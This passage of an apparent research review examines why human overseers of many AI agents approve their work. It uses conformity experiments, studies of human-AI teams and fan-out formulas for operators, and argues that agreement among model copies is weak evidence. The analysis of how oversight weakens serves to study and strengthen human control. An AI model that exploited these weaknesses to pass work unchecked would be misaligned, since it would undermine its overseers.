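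Higher status does not solve the problem of limited attention, because it does not give overseers more time to read. If respected overseers with real authority still approve nearly everything, that is evidence for the attention explanation and against the social one. An experiment could test this by giving every overseer the same agents and the same queue of requests, but making refusals final for half of them and letting a manager overturn the refusals of the rest. The two groups should check differently if status matters, and should miss about the same number of errors if overload is the whole problem.

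## Experiments that put people in the minority among AI teammates

A few researchers have varied how many members of a group were AI agents, to test more directly whether people react to a majority of agents as they do to a majority of colleagues. Studies of saleswomen, union officials and nurses cannot show this.

*What Happens When AI Becomes Part of the Team?* (Eller College of Management, 2026) describes the test closest to ordinary office work, by Agrim Sachdeva of the University of Arizona. Participants made retail advertisements that combined text, an image and a slide design. Some teams were all human, some had as many agents as people, and the most lopsided had one person and three agents. The agents appeared as named team members, not background tools.

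Sachdeva looked at faultlines and team identification, which are easy to confuse. A faultline is a perceived split of a team into subgroups, here people and agents. Team identification is the feeling that "this is my team". A person can notice a faultline and still identify with the whole team, much as a supporter of one political party can still identify with the country.

Participants were more likely to see a faultline when a team had equal numbers of people and agents, but they identified less with the team when agents outnumbered people. They were also less satisfied with the process and the result in mostly AI teams, although those teams' work was as good as the human teams' work. A faultline may be less obvious in a mostly AI team because a lone person among three agents has no human subgroup to belong to, even though that person feels less at home.

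These findings indicate the direction of the effect but not its size, because the interview includes no sample size or statistics. They probably come from Sachdeva's project with Brendel and Lichtenberg on the make-up of human-AI teams, which Sachdeva lists as still in progress.

Lower identification is one part of disengagement, so this is direct evidence for one of the forecasts about overseers. It also favours the social explanation, since a shortage of attention would not obviously make people feel that a team is not theirs. The evidence on effort is less clear. The advertisements were equally good, which could mean that participants worked as hard as ever or that the agents made up the difference. Participants on mostly AI teams felt that the team had worked less hard together, but this may have been accurate, since three of the four members were software.

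### Outnumbered or alone

Sachdeva found that a single visible agent caused no such problem in a mostly human team, but one person paired with one agent also had problems, even though nobody was outnumbered. Sachdeva concludes that people need at least one other person on the team.

That suggests the main result may come from the lack of human company, not the ratio of agents to people, since the person working with three agents was also the only human there. A second overseer could then help a great deal, even in a team with eighteen agents, but would help much less if the ratio causes the harm. Comparing one person and three agents with two people and six agents would separate the two explanations, because the ratio would be the same.

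Some research on trust, rather than belonging, also suggests that results from one person with one agent don't carry over to larger teams. Hedrih (2024), in *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size, study finds*, reports Dutch research in which people in teams of two trusted a human teammate more than an AI one, while people in teams of three trusted them about equally.

There is weaker support for the claim that a single agent among several people is harmless. SmarterArticles' *The Loudest Voice in the Room* (2026) describes an experiment by Nia Nixon and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine. Undergraduates in groups of three had about eighteen minutes to decide whether to send rescuers after a stranded climber. In 16 of the 33 groups, one member was an AI system with the persona of a fellow student. It talked more than anyone else in every group it joined and contributed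 the least new information. From the start, the two students responded less to each other and reported a weaker sense of belonging and status.

An agent can therefore lower people's sense of status even when people outnumber it. The two experiments may disagree because Nixon's agent competed for space in a conversation, while a team making an advertisement can divide its work into distinct pieces. An earlier laboratory experiment by Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva (2023), which Indiana University summarises, suggests a milder harm. People were less satisfied with the process when a teammate was an AI system, but were about as willing to work with it as with a person. They rated the AI teammate higher on ability and lower on benevolence.

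Sachdeva advises companies to keep visible agents in the minority where possible, to avoid leaving one person alone with one agent, and to avoid equal numbers of people and agents if that makes a team feel split. Sachdeva also suggests showing people one agent that coordinates the rest. Keeping eighteen agents in the minority would take at least nineteen people, which defeats the purpose of having the agents. For a company with many agents, the advice that would still be useful is to give each overseer a human colleague.

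### Who adapts to whom

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) varied the mix of people and AI agents more finely, in groups of 24. Everyone in a group saw the same abstract figure made of geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, a computer paired the players at random, and each player described the figure in one English sentence. Partners then saw each other's sentences and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores. They knew that some players might be AI agents, but not how many or which.

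The table gives the average similarity of the players' final descriptions, where identical descriptions would score 1. The last column compares how far people and agents had moved towards each other's original way of describing the figure.

| Agents | People | Similarity at the end | Who moved further |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 | |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 | Agents, but this may be chance |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 | People |
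| 12 | 12 | 0.59 | People |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 | People |

Chen and colleagues report that a few agents helped the group to agree, mostly on the kind of description people preferred. The group with three agents, for example, settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit". Agreement was much weaker with eight or twelve agents. It was strong again with eighteen, but that group settled on the kind of description the agents preferred, with words such as "triangle" and "asymmetrical". The six people in that group agreed less with the final description than the people in the group with three agents did.

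The number of agents partly explains this. When 18 of the 24 players are agents, a person meets an agent in about 78% of rounds, so it helps to learn to write like one. But people also moved further than agents when there were only eight agents and a person met one in about 35% of rounds. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the agents' similarity to one another. All the agents ran on the same model, so they began with similar descriptions, and they changed theirs less than people did in the early rounds. The 16 people began with different ideas, so they had no comparable shared position to defend.

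The similarity score recovered at eighteen agents, but the high score partly measures how well the agents agreed with each other. The score averages over every pair of players, and more than half of the pairs in that group consisted of two agents, which had been similar from the beginning.

The experiment also had only one group for each row of the table. Chen and colleagues' statistical tests compare individuals, who are not independent because they spent 40 rounds copying one another. If one group happened to find a good description early, its success could look like an effect of the ratio of people to agents. The weak agreement with eight agents is the most reliable result, because two further groups with eight agents and slightly different instructions did no better. The findings for eighteen agents come from six people in one group.

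In another group, the eight agents ran on a weaker model, and similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73. The ratio of agents to people was the same, so it cannot have been the only cause of the poor agreement. Chen and colleagues think the weaker model was too inconsistent from round to round to sway people in any direction. This is a problem for forecasts based only on the ratio, because the effect of eight agents may change each time a company upgrades its model.

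After the game, people reviewed nine of their rounds, guessed whether each partner had been a person or an agent, and rated how willing they would be to adopt the partner's sentence. In groups where agents were at most half of the players, people were less willing to adopt a sentence they thought an agent had written. Among the six people in the group with eighteen agents, the preference reversed, by nearly a point on a five-point scale. These six were more willing to use the agents' sentences than people in any other group, although they liked their group's result the least.

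The figure had no correct description, and the game paid people for matching their partners. Someone who judged independently that "asymmetrical triangle" would earn more than "rabbit" would therefore have written the same thing as someone who deferred to their partners without judging. The answers are not clear evidence of deference, though pressure to conform may have played a part.

### When following the agents wastes time

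*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) used a game in which players did worse by choosing what the majority chose. Twenty commuters chose between two identical roads, 40 times in a row. If *n* of the 20 took a road, the journey took 20 + 80 × *n*/20 minutes, so everyone took an hour when the commuters split evenly. Before each choice, a message named the road that had been less crowded the day before and warned that many drivers might now switch to it.

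The agents, which ran on a small GPT model, overreacted to the warning. Nearly all of them avoided the recommended road, apparently because they predicted that the others would crowd it, and so they crowded the other road day after day. In all-human groups, people split about evenly between the two roads and averaged about 62 minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues then ran 24 mixed groups, eight for each number of agents.

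| Agents | People | People's choices that followed the tip | People's average journey | Agents' average journey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 65% | 61 min | 61 min |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 57 min | 67 min |
| 15 | 5 | 91% | 44 min | 80 min |

The more agents there were, the more consistently people did the opposite of the agents. If all fifteen agents take one road and all five people take the other, the formula gives 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people, so the people came close to the best they could do. They partly learned to do this as they played. In the groups with fifteen agents, people followed the tip in 62% of their choices in the first few rounds and 95% in the last ten.

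Outnumbered people therefore don't always conform. They moved towards the agents in the description game, which rewarded matching them, and away from them in the route game, which rewarded differing from them. Both results fit the idea that people do what the game rewards, and can be explained without assuming that people felt like a minority.

The route game is somewhat reassuring about oversight, because an overseer's job is to notice when the agents are all making the same mistake. But the commuters learned the length of their journey after every choice, whereas an overseer who approves a bad change to a program may not hear about it for months. The commuters also had nothing to review, and no agent argued with them about the route.

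This experiment is stronger than the description game because it had eight groups for each mix, but it also has faults. The mix was related to when people were recruited, and the researchers completed some groups under rules they had amended after seeing early results. The agents' behaviour also varied by model. Agents from two other model families shifted in the same direction after the warning but did not get stuck on one road.

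Ezaki and colleagues also asked people to estimate what share of the players had been agents. The average estimates were 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. People in the groups with five agents made up three-quarters of the players but thought, on average, that they had been in the minority.

A saleswoman at Indsco could see that she was the only woman in the room, but people who work with agents through a screen may misjudge the ratio. A theory about how it feels to be rare applies to the ratio people believe, so a survey of overseers should record both how many agents they think they work with and the actual number.

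### Being outnumbered without knowing it

People in a third experiment did not know that agents were involved. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) put 905 adults into online groups of three for a ten-minute text chat. Each group ranked items for survival in the cold, discussed an ethical dilemma or did some creative writing. Some groups were all human, some included one agent, and some had one person and two agents. Every member, human or agent, appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob.

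Yan and colleagues made each agent either supportive or contrarian. Supportive agents encouraged the others and looked for agreement, while contrarian agents questioned and dissented. Contrarian agents lowered people's psychological safety, the sense that one can speak up without being embarrassed or punished, and outside raters judged that they made the discussion worse. Supportive agents improved the discussion but did not change psychological safety. People were poor at telling which teammates were agents, and the effects persisted when the researchers accounted for differences in how well people could tell.

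In this experiment each of 266 people was alone with two agents, far more people than were outnumbered in either game. Nobody had told them that the agents were machines, so they cannot have felt outnumbered by machines, and whatever made some of them less comfortable was in the conversation itself. Kanter attributed a token's unease to her rarity, but an awkward colleague can cause unease at any ratio. An overseer who seems intimidated by a team of agents may be reacting to how the agents write, which is much easier to change than how many there are.

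Musick and colleagues tried the reverse in 2021, in *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* All 46 teams were made up entirely of people, but in two conditions the researchers led participants to believe that one or more teammates were autonomous agents. In interviews afterwards, different themes emerged depending on what participants believed about their team. Beliefs about who is a machine can therefore matter even when no machine is present, although interviews don't measure how much.

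*Who/What is My Teammate?* (McNeese, Schelble and colleagues, 2021) used real AI teammates in a simulated emergency. It compared four kinds of team: all human, two people with one agent, one person with two agents, and all agents. Mixed teams performed better than all-human teams, and all-agent teams performed best. But members of mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than members of all-human teams did. As in Sachdeva's study, people's perceptions of their team did not reflect how well it performed.

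Both of these experiments came before agents built on language models. McNeese and colleagues wrote that AI teammates often didn't use natural language because the technology was unreliable, which would explain much of the missing shared understanding. The team researcher Kate Bezrukova has proposed treating the public release of ChatGPT in 2022 as a boundary between two periods (University at Buffalo, 2025), which would put the 58% figure in the earlier one. An agent that can explain itself in a chat is a different sort of teammate, but Sachdeva's results suggest that being able to talk to agents doesn't make people feel that a mostly AI team is theirs.

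### How the effects compare with Kanter's proportions

Kanter expected a minority to have a harder time as its share of the group shrank. The closest result so far is the drop in identification in Sachdeva's study once people were outnumbered. The faultline was clearest when numbers were equal, though Kanter called that mix balanced and expected it to be the least divided. Chen and colleagues also found the weakest agreement when agents made up between a third and a half of the group.

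These two results are closer to Bierstedt's view that tension peaks near equal numbers. The resemblance may be a coincidence, since one result is about a feeling about the team and the other is about the wording of sentences. If it holds up, friction should ease as a company adds agents, but less friction would not necessarily mean that people were satisfied. The six people among eighteen agents ended up in a group that agreed strongly on something they did not much like, and a manager who looked only at the level of agreement would have thought it was going well.

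None of the experiments put people in a group as lopsided as the ones Kanter studied. The smallest share of people was 25% in Sachdeva's teams and in both games, and a third in Yan and colleagues' groups. Kanter would have called all of these groups tilted. Two overseers working with eighteen agents make up only 10% of their team, so any forecast about them extrapolates well beyond the data. Her categories are less distinct in small teams, however, because one person working with three agents is in a tilted group by proportion but, like a lone token, has nobody to form an alliance with.

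The only skewed mixed group was Chen and colleagues' group of 21 people and three agents. The agents seem to have adapted to the human majority, as some of the saleswomen did to theirs. They were instructed to earn points by matching their partners, and had no evident wish to be accepted. Behaviour that looks like a token trying to fit in can therefore come from incentives alone.

*From Dyads to Groups* (2026) goes slightly further than the others, with up to four agents to one person, but these agents gave emotional support and did no work. In the part that varied the number of agents, 137 people talked to two, three or four. Adding agents brought diminishing returns in how effective the support seemed. One explanation the paper offers is that extra agents who all do the same thing give people more to process without more help. That explanation relies on people's limited attention and doesn't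 depend on their being in the minority.

### Peers, not supervisors

In the two games and in Yan and colleagues' chats, people did the same job as the agents. They wrote descriptions, chose roads or argued about survival gear, and none of them could give an agent an order, reject its work or switch it off. Sachdeva's participants also worked as team members. Nobody would have blamed the participants for what an agent did. An overseer has authority over the agents and is blamed for what they do, and either could change how it feels to be outnumbered.

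The wider literature has the same gap. Most of the experiments that Hughes and Habli reviewed paired one person with one AI system, and none had a manager outside the team. In one of the experiments closest to oversight, a person worked with five AI drones, showing them how to move and correcting them when necessary. McNeese and colleagues noted in 2021 that most earlier research had put people in a supervisory role over automated systems, and welcomed the chance to study people as the systems' peers instead. Many companies have since put people back in the supervisory role, now over far more capable systems.

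The difference in role may make the experiments too pessimistic about identification with the team. Someone hired to make advertisements with a team has reason to mind when the team doesn't feel like theirs, but a supervisor may never have expected to belong and may do the job well without that feeling. But a supervisor who feels no attachment to the team may also care less about what it produces. Sachdeva's study had no supervisors, so it can't show which is true.

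Part of Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests what authority over the agents might do. In one of the groups with eight agents, the researchers told the agents to lean strongly towards their partners' wording. The group agreed about as well as before, but an index of how far the agents shaped its ideas, relative to its vocabulary, fell by 43%. When the researchers instead told the agents to stick to their own wording, the index more than doubled and agreement got worse. The players had no access to these instructions, but a real overseer often writes them and could use them to make the agents a much weaker majority.

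## Deference when several agents agree

People follow a majority for two main reasons. The first, which psychologists call informational conformity, is that agreement is evidence. If five colleagues read a contract the same way, a sixth who reads it differently has some reason for doubt. The second, normative conformity, is a wish to fit in, or at least to avoid the awkwardness of standing apart. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard definitions, in which informational conformity means accepting what others say "as evidence about reality" and normative conformity means wanting to "conform with the expectations of another".

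Only normative conformity fits the social explanation of why overseers fail, because it requires a person who cares what the agents, or the people watching, will think. Informational conformity needs no social feeling, since someone could defer to five agents as they would trust five thermometers with the same reading. Both kinds differ from running out of attention, although a person with no time to check has an obvious reason to follow the majority instead.

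### Asch's experiment

The American psychologist Solomon Asch ran the classic experiment. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes a version in which one college student sat in a group of seven to nine people, who each said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth in length. The others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds they all gave the same wrong answer. People on their own get this comparison wrong less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students tested accepted the wrong answer in 36.8% of the rounds where the majority gave one. About a quarter of the students never did.

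Students made more errors as the majority grew, but only until it reached three people. They made errors 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three. The rate then stayed between 31% and 37%, even against fifteen.

Unanimity mattered more. Students made a quarter as many errors when they had one ally who answered correctly. Even a dissenter who was further from the truth than the majority cut errors to 9%, so a dissenter could help without agreeing with the student. But when an ally joined the majority after six rounds, students then made about as many errors as if they had never had an ally. They made fewer if the ally left for an appointment instead.

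In interviews, Asch found both kinds of conformity. Some students had decided "I am wrong, they are right", while others took their disagreement as a defect in themselves and tried to hide it. Many who conformed suspected that the others were just following the first person to answer. Evidently, suspecting that a group's opinions are copied is not enough to make people ignore them.

In Asch's experiments, students faced a majority of other students. *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are* (Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues, 1990) varied who the majority were. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) reports that people accepted an obviously wrong answer 32% of the time when nobody mentioned groups, 58% when the majority belonged to their own group, and 8% when it belonged to another. Abrams and colleagues argue that both kinds of conformity depend on seeing the others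 as members of one's own group.

If overseers see AI agents as different in kind from themselves, this finding predicts less deference. Sachdeva found that people identified less with a team once agents outnumbered them, so a person in such a team should be fairly hard to sway. Low identification would then harm engagement but give some protection against deference. This inference is uncertain because the majorities in the 1990 study were people, and an overseer may see an agent as an expert rather than a member of a rival group.

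### Robots in place of people

Researchers tested whether people conform to robots well before chatbots became common. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) summarises three of these studies. In 2014 Jürgen Brandstetter and colleagues repeated Asch's experiment with robots and found no significant conformity to them. Vollmer and colleagues found that children conformed to a group of robots while adults tended to resist. Salomons and colleagues used a different version of the task and found that people did conform.

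Task difficulty probably explains part of the disagreement. *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) reports that people conform less to robots than to other people on simple visual questions, but that informational conformity to robots grows when the answer is uncertain, as in judging someone's emotions. *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026) cites other robot studies showing that people conform more to robots they trust, and that they see robots as a group only when there are at least three.

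Studies in which the right answer is uncertain are a better guide to overseers' behaviour than studies in which people compare the lengths of lines. An adult who can see which line is longer doesn't need a robot's opinion and has little desire for its approval. Overseers can rarely see the answer so easily, since they can't tell at a glance whether, for example, a large change to a program is safe.

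### Three agents and five

To test whether the number of speakers has an effect by itself, researchers have to vary it while keeping the arguments the same. Song and colleagues did this with 93 people, who discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents argued for the person's side on one topic and against it on the other. They mostly followed a script, and a single agent made all the arguments that groups of three or five divided among themselves.

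When the agents disagreed with people, those who faced three agents moved about half a point towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those who faced one moved slightly away from it. Five agents did not produce a significantly larger shift than one. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt that five agents saying the same thing threatened their freedom to choose, and that some held more firmly to their own views. But when the agents agreed with people, five agents left them with more extreme views than three did.

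The sample is too small to establish with confidence that three is the most persuasive number of agents. Each group had about thirty people, and only one of the two topics showed an effect on its own. The five-agent group was also about seven years younger on average, and age was related to some of the effects.

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how the number of AI advisers affects people's decisions on questions with right answers, using 260 people in Japan. Each person made 50 predictions of a single type: whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether a speed dater wanted to meet a partner again. They first gave their own answer, then read advice from one, three or five AI advisers and made the final decision. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right in exactly 35 of the 50 cases, and GPT-4o wrote up their reasons.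 The advisers could not act, so they were not strictly agents, but the person's role was close to an overseer's.

Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. Three advisers helped more than one did in two of the three tasks. In the income task, for example, final accuracy was 73.7% with three advisers and 70.6% with one. Five advisers were not significantly better than one. People also did not switch to the majority's answer more often as the number of advisers grew.

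In all three experiments, going from three opponents to five or more had little or no further effect. Nobody in the two AI studies faced more than five, but if the pattern holds, an overseer whose eighteen agents all agree should be no more inclined to give way than one with three. Checking eighteen agents takes much more work than checking three, so if companies find that overseers approve more and more as the number of agents rises from three to eighteen, limited attention is a better explanation than conformity.

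### One agent that disagrees

Tsuchiya and Baba recorded how often people followed their advisers when the advisers agreed and when they disagreed, but did not control whether they agreed. The figures below are for panels of three advisers, in cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

| Prediction | Kept a right answer when all three advisers were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of the three were wrong | Adopted the right answer when all three gave it | Adopted the right answer when two of the three gave it |
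|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

Having one adviser on their side made people more likely to keep their own answer, whether or not it was right. They were two to three times as likely to stick to a right answer, an effect Asch found with human allies, but also much less likely to give up a wrong one. The two effects roughly cancelled out. People who began by disagreeing with the panel ended up right 53 to 57% of the time when it was unanimous and 47 to 51% when it was split.

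Some of the difference may come from the questions, since cases that all three advisers get wrong probably differ from cases on which they disagree, and a person who is right when all three are wrong may be less sure of the answer. With five advisers, a lone dissenter also reduced switching from 67% to 38% in the reoffending task and from 65% to 42% in the dating task. The fall from 88% to 74% in the income task could be due to chance. When the panel split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy in any task.

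Sasaki and Inaba studied a second agent that was, like the person, a target of persuasion. An agent running on GPT-4.1 spent five turns urging each of 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or balanced meals. A quarter of them chatted with it alone. The rest were joined by the second agent, Yuu, which began by raising doubts. Yuu gave in at the third turn in two of the three groups it joined, and never gave in in the other.

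People who watched Yuu hold out changed their attitudes by 0.36 points less, on a five-point scale, than people who had no companion, and by 0.63 points less than people who had first chatted with Yuu and then watched it give in. Neither group that saw Yuu give in changed significantly more than people who were alone with the persuader. The paper's title therefore claims too much. A second agent's resistance made people harder to persuade, but there is no clear evidence that seeing it give in made them easier to persuade.

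People's ratings of how far they had accepted the advice jumped at the turn when Yuu gave in. However, they made those ratings afterwards, looking back over the whole conversation. Yuu's earlier doubts had also been holding their acceptance down, so it may have jumped only because those doubts stopped.

Allies can also change sides during a discussion. Lee and Lee had 127 people in Britain and the United States discuss one matter of values, such as whether restaurant customers must always tip, and one factual claim, such as whether koalas are bears. Each person talked with three GPT-4o agents for four rounds. In one condition, all three agents opposed the person throughout. In another, one opposed the person and two supported them. The third condition began the same way, but one supporter switched sides in the third round and the other in the fourth.

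On factual claims, people's opinions moved most when all three agents opposed them from the start. They moved about 0.7 to 1.1 standard deviations more than in the group whose allies defected and, in the last two rounds, about 0.7 more than in the group that kept its allies. On matters of values, the arrangement made no difference. But these figures measure movement in either direction, and net movement towards the agents did not differ reliably between the conditions. Nor did the share of people who changed sides at least once on the factual claim, which was 46% with three opponents, 26% with one and 37% with defecting allies.

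The experiment therefore shows that a united group of agents unsettled people's opinions, but not that it persuaded them. The results are also hard to apply to errors, because the agents opposed whatever the person had said first. They argued for the truth with some people and for a falsehood with others, and the comparisons combine both cases.

The defecting agents do not seem to have had the effect of Asch's defecting ally. People whose supporters switched still moved about one standard deviation less by the end than people who had faced three opponents all along. They had only one round to respond to full opposition, which may not have been enough, and they may also have found the switch suspicious. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), a shorter account of the same experiment, reports that growing agreement made some people more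 confident, but an agent that switched without explanation made others suspect that somebody had orchestrated the switch.

### Evidence or pressure

The studies disagree about why people follow agents. Song and colleagues found signs of pressure. On a seven-point scale, people rated the feeling that they had to agree at about 3.8 with five agents and 3 with one. One person in the five-agent group compared it to a high-school clique. Participants did not report that more agents had more influence as a source of information.

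Most people did not mention feeling pressure in their written answers. Those who did made up 20% of the people who talked with five agents, 12% with three agents and 3% with one. The experiment may also have created some of this pressure by using a host agent, which ordinary tools for managing agents don't have. The host pointed out to people that the others all agreed, and two participants in the three-agent group gave this as the reason they had felt left out.

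Tsuchiya and Baba found the reverse. People's average rating of how pushy the AI felt never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from zero to six, yet they gave up many right answers when the panel unanimously disagreed. Several said they had taken the majority as a sign of the right answer, and a few said they had felt obliged to go along. Tsuchiya and Baba also checked whether people who felt more pressure or thought the AI more intelligent switched more. Only three of 18 correlations were significant, and chance alone would produce about one, so they are weak evidence about motive.

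The difference in tasks can account for most of this. Agreement among agents is better evidence about a fact, such as whether a defendant reoffended, than about a question nobody can look up, such as whether society should welcome self-driving cars. Any effect of agreement on the second kind of question has to come from something other than its value as evidence. Lee and Lee's results fit this reading, since opposition from all three agents made a difference on factual questions but not on questions of value. Most of what overseers check, such as whether code works or an invoice is correct, is closer to the factual questions.

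A second experiment by Tsuchiya and Baba tested the social explanation almost directly. They gave the three advisers names, photographs of faces and a chatty style, and showed them to 88 new people. People rated these advisers as more human-like, but they were no more likely to follow them, and no more or less accurate. If people deferred because they felt outnumbered by colleagues, making the advisers more like colleagues should have changed how people responded. With about thirty people per task, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but there is no sign of a large one.

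The best evidence for a social effect is the chat with Yuu. Among people who saw Yuu give in, those who had first spent five turns talking with it about exercise, sleep or cleaning changed their attitudes by 0.43 points more than those who had not. Sasaki and Inaba attribute this to familiarity. Overseers who talk to the same named agent every day could become more open to its view in the same way. But eating habits depend partly on personal motivation, and a friendly companion may be better at getting someone to want regular meals than at convincing them that code is correct.

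Agreement can also put people off. Lee and Lee's participants trusted the three agents less and found them less useful when all three opposed the participant than when the agents were divided. One person correctly thought the agreement "looked coordinated or scripted".

### When deferring is the rational choice

One objection is that people who follow several accurate agents are not failing, because a good reviewer sometimes defers to better judges. In Tsuchiya and Baba's study, the advisers were right 70% of the time and people 64%, so a person who ignored the advisers would usually have done worse.

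How much weight agreement deserves depends on whether the agents make their mistakes independently. Suppose five agents each get a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three of them are right is

0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.94.

If five agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 94% of the time. If the five are copies that make identical errors, the majority is right 80% of the time, the same as one agent alone.

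The difference between independent agents and copies is larger when all five agree, which is the result most likely to convince an overseer. Five independent agents agree on the right answer about 33% of the time and on the wrong one about 0.03% of the time, so a unanimous answer is right 99.9% of the time. Five copies always agree, and they are wrong one time in five. Partial independence helps only a little. If the agents share a single answer half the time and judge independently the other half, a unanimous answer is right about 85% of the time.

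Deferring can be reasonable even when the agents are copies. When an overseer who is right 70% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the agents' errors, disagrees with all five, the agents are right 99.8% of the time if they are independent and 63% of the time if they are copies. An overseer who has to choose immediately should go with the agents in both cases, but a 37% chance that they are wrong is a good reason to stop and investigate, while a 0.2% chance is not. An overseer who is right 85% of the time should trust their own judgement over the copies', because the copies would be wrong in 59% of the disagreements. Safety therefore depends on whether disagreement leads to a check, and none of these experiments gave people the means to make one.

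Real agents fall between copies and independent judges. Agents that run on the same model tend to start from similar answers, as Chen and colleagues' agents did in the description game. Different models can also pick up errors from each other. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models questions with one correct answer and showed them seven peers that all gave the same wrong one. On average, the models switched to the peers' answer 13% of the time. This rose to 17% when the prompt presented the model and its peers as AI assistants in a study that also included humans, and fell to 7% when the peers were unlabelled and the model reasoned step by step before answering. Having one correct peer from the same group as the majority made no difference, though it would have helped a person a good deal.

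A company that adds agents to review the first agent's work may therefore get more agreement without much more evidence, particularly if the reviewers can see the other agents' conclusions. The overseer may not see any remaining disagreement. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, by Ko, Shin and colleagues, studies the common arrangement in which one agent combines its peers' views into a final decision, and treats that agent's tendency to conform to its peers as a threat to its reliability.

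It is unclear whether people take any of this into account. Song and colleagues think their participants may have heard five agreeing agents as one system repeating itself, but they did not test this. Some of Lee and Lee's participants judged whether the agents were independent, dismissing those that agreed with them as "yes-men" and giving more credit to the one that dissented. That is sensible, but disagreement is not a reliable sign of independence, since a dissenting agent may run on the same model with different instructions, as it did in their study.

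### A person with the power to overrule

Tsuchiya and Baba's participants had the final decision in every case, yet they gave up 58 to 79% of their right answers when a panel of three was unanimously wrong. Formal authority is therefore not enough to prevent deference. The result also counts against one version of the attention explanation, that people defer because they skip the explanations they are given. After each piece of advice, participants had to show they had read it by picking out the facts it relied on.

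The problem could be worse in real oversight than in the experiment, which measured how often people abandon an independent judgement. Participants committed themselves to an answer before they saw any advice, which gave them something to defend. An overseer normally sees the agents' proposal first and may never form a separate view. Participants also had nobody waiting for them, and wrongly following the advice had no consequences for them.

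Having to answer for a decision, by contrast, might make overseers harder to sway. People resisted a wrong unanimous panel twice as often when predicting reoffending as when predicting income, and the researchers had reminded the reoffending group that such predictions matter in real life. One participant in that group wrote that they couldn't let the AI take responsibility. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and people also thought the AI was especially competent with numbers, so this evidence is only suggestive.

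An overseer's power over the agents should weaken normative pressure in particular. Asch's students had to contradict their peers out loud and then stay seated beside them. An overseer can refuse an agent's action without hurting anyone's feelings, and can close the session to end an argument. A manager is more likely than the agents to make an overseer feel embarrassed, but no experiment here included a manager.

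The agents in these studies also stated their opinions one after another, so people could count them. Overseers more often receive finished work with a note that the tests passed and a reviewing agent found no problems. Some designers propose adding a dissenting agent as a remedy, but it can affect the decision only if its objection reaches the person deciding.

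## One operator for many robots or vehicles

People supervised large numbers of machines long before they worked alongside AI agents. Someone who controls ten drones is as outnumbered as someone who oversees ten agents, but has little reason to see the drones as colleagues or care about their approval. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich say they want robots to be "effective servants". If drone and robot operators also stop paying attention and accept whatever the machines do, being in a social minority isn't needed to explain the same failures among overseers of AI agents, although it might make them worse.

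### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich define neglect time as how long a machine can run unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is roughly how long the operator then takes to put it right, including time spent thinking. Fan-out is the number of machines one person can handle:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose each machine runs for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of help. While one machine runs, the operator can help five others, so the fan-out is 10/2 + 1 = 6. Six machines keep the operator busy all the time. Twenty machines need 40 minutes of help every 12 minutes, so the operator has only 36 seconds for each. If the operator gives each machine the full two minutes, a round takes 40 minutes, and each machine runs for ten minutes and then waits 28 minutes for help.

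When an operator has too little time for all the robots, the shortage is obvious because robots that need help stand idle. An overseer can approve an AI agent's request in a second without reading it, so the same shortage may show up only as errors that nobody caught.

Olsen and Wood tested the formula experimentally in *Fan-out*. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), performance in their simulated search task levelled off at about eight robots, and Olsen and Wood expected the limit to depend heavily on the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve.

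Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich found that people often stepped in before the robot detected a problem, for example when it was heading for a dead end, and they note that people who distrust a robot step in sooner. If an operator stops checking, the machines will therefore look very reliable in the logs. A company that used those logs to decide how many agents each person can oversee would give the most agents to the people who check least.

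### Waiting and not noticing

The formula assumes that machines need help one at a time and that the operator notices at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding the time a machine spends waiting:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting makes a large difference even if the operator's attention never lapses. Suppose the six machines in the example need help at random moments and both times are exponentially distributed, as the simplest queueing models assume. Each machine then waits about 2.85 minutes on average, and the corrected formula gives 10/4.85 + 1, or about three machines. The practical limit is between three and six, because waits are shorter with fewer machines.

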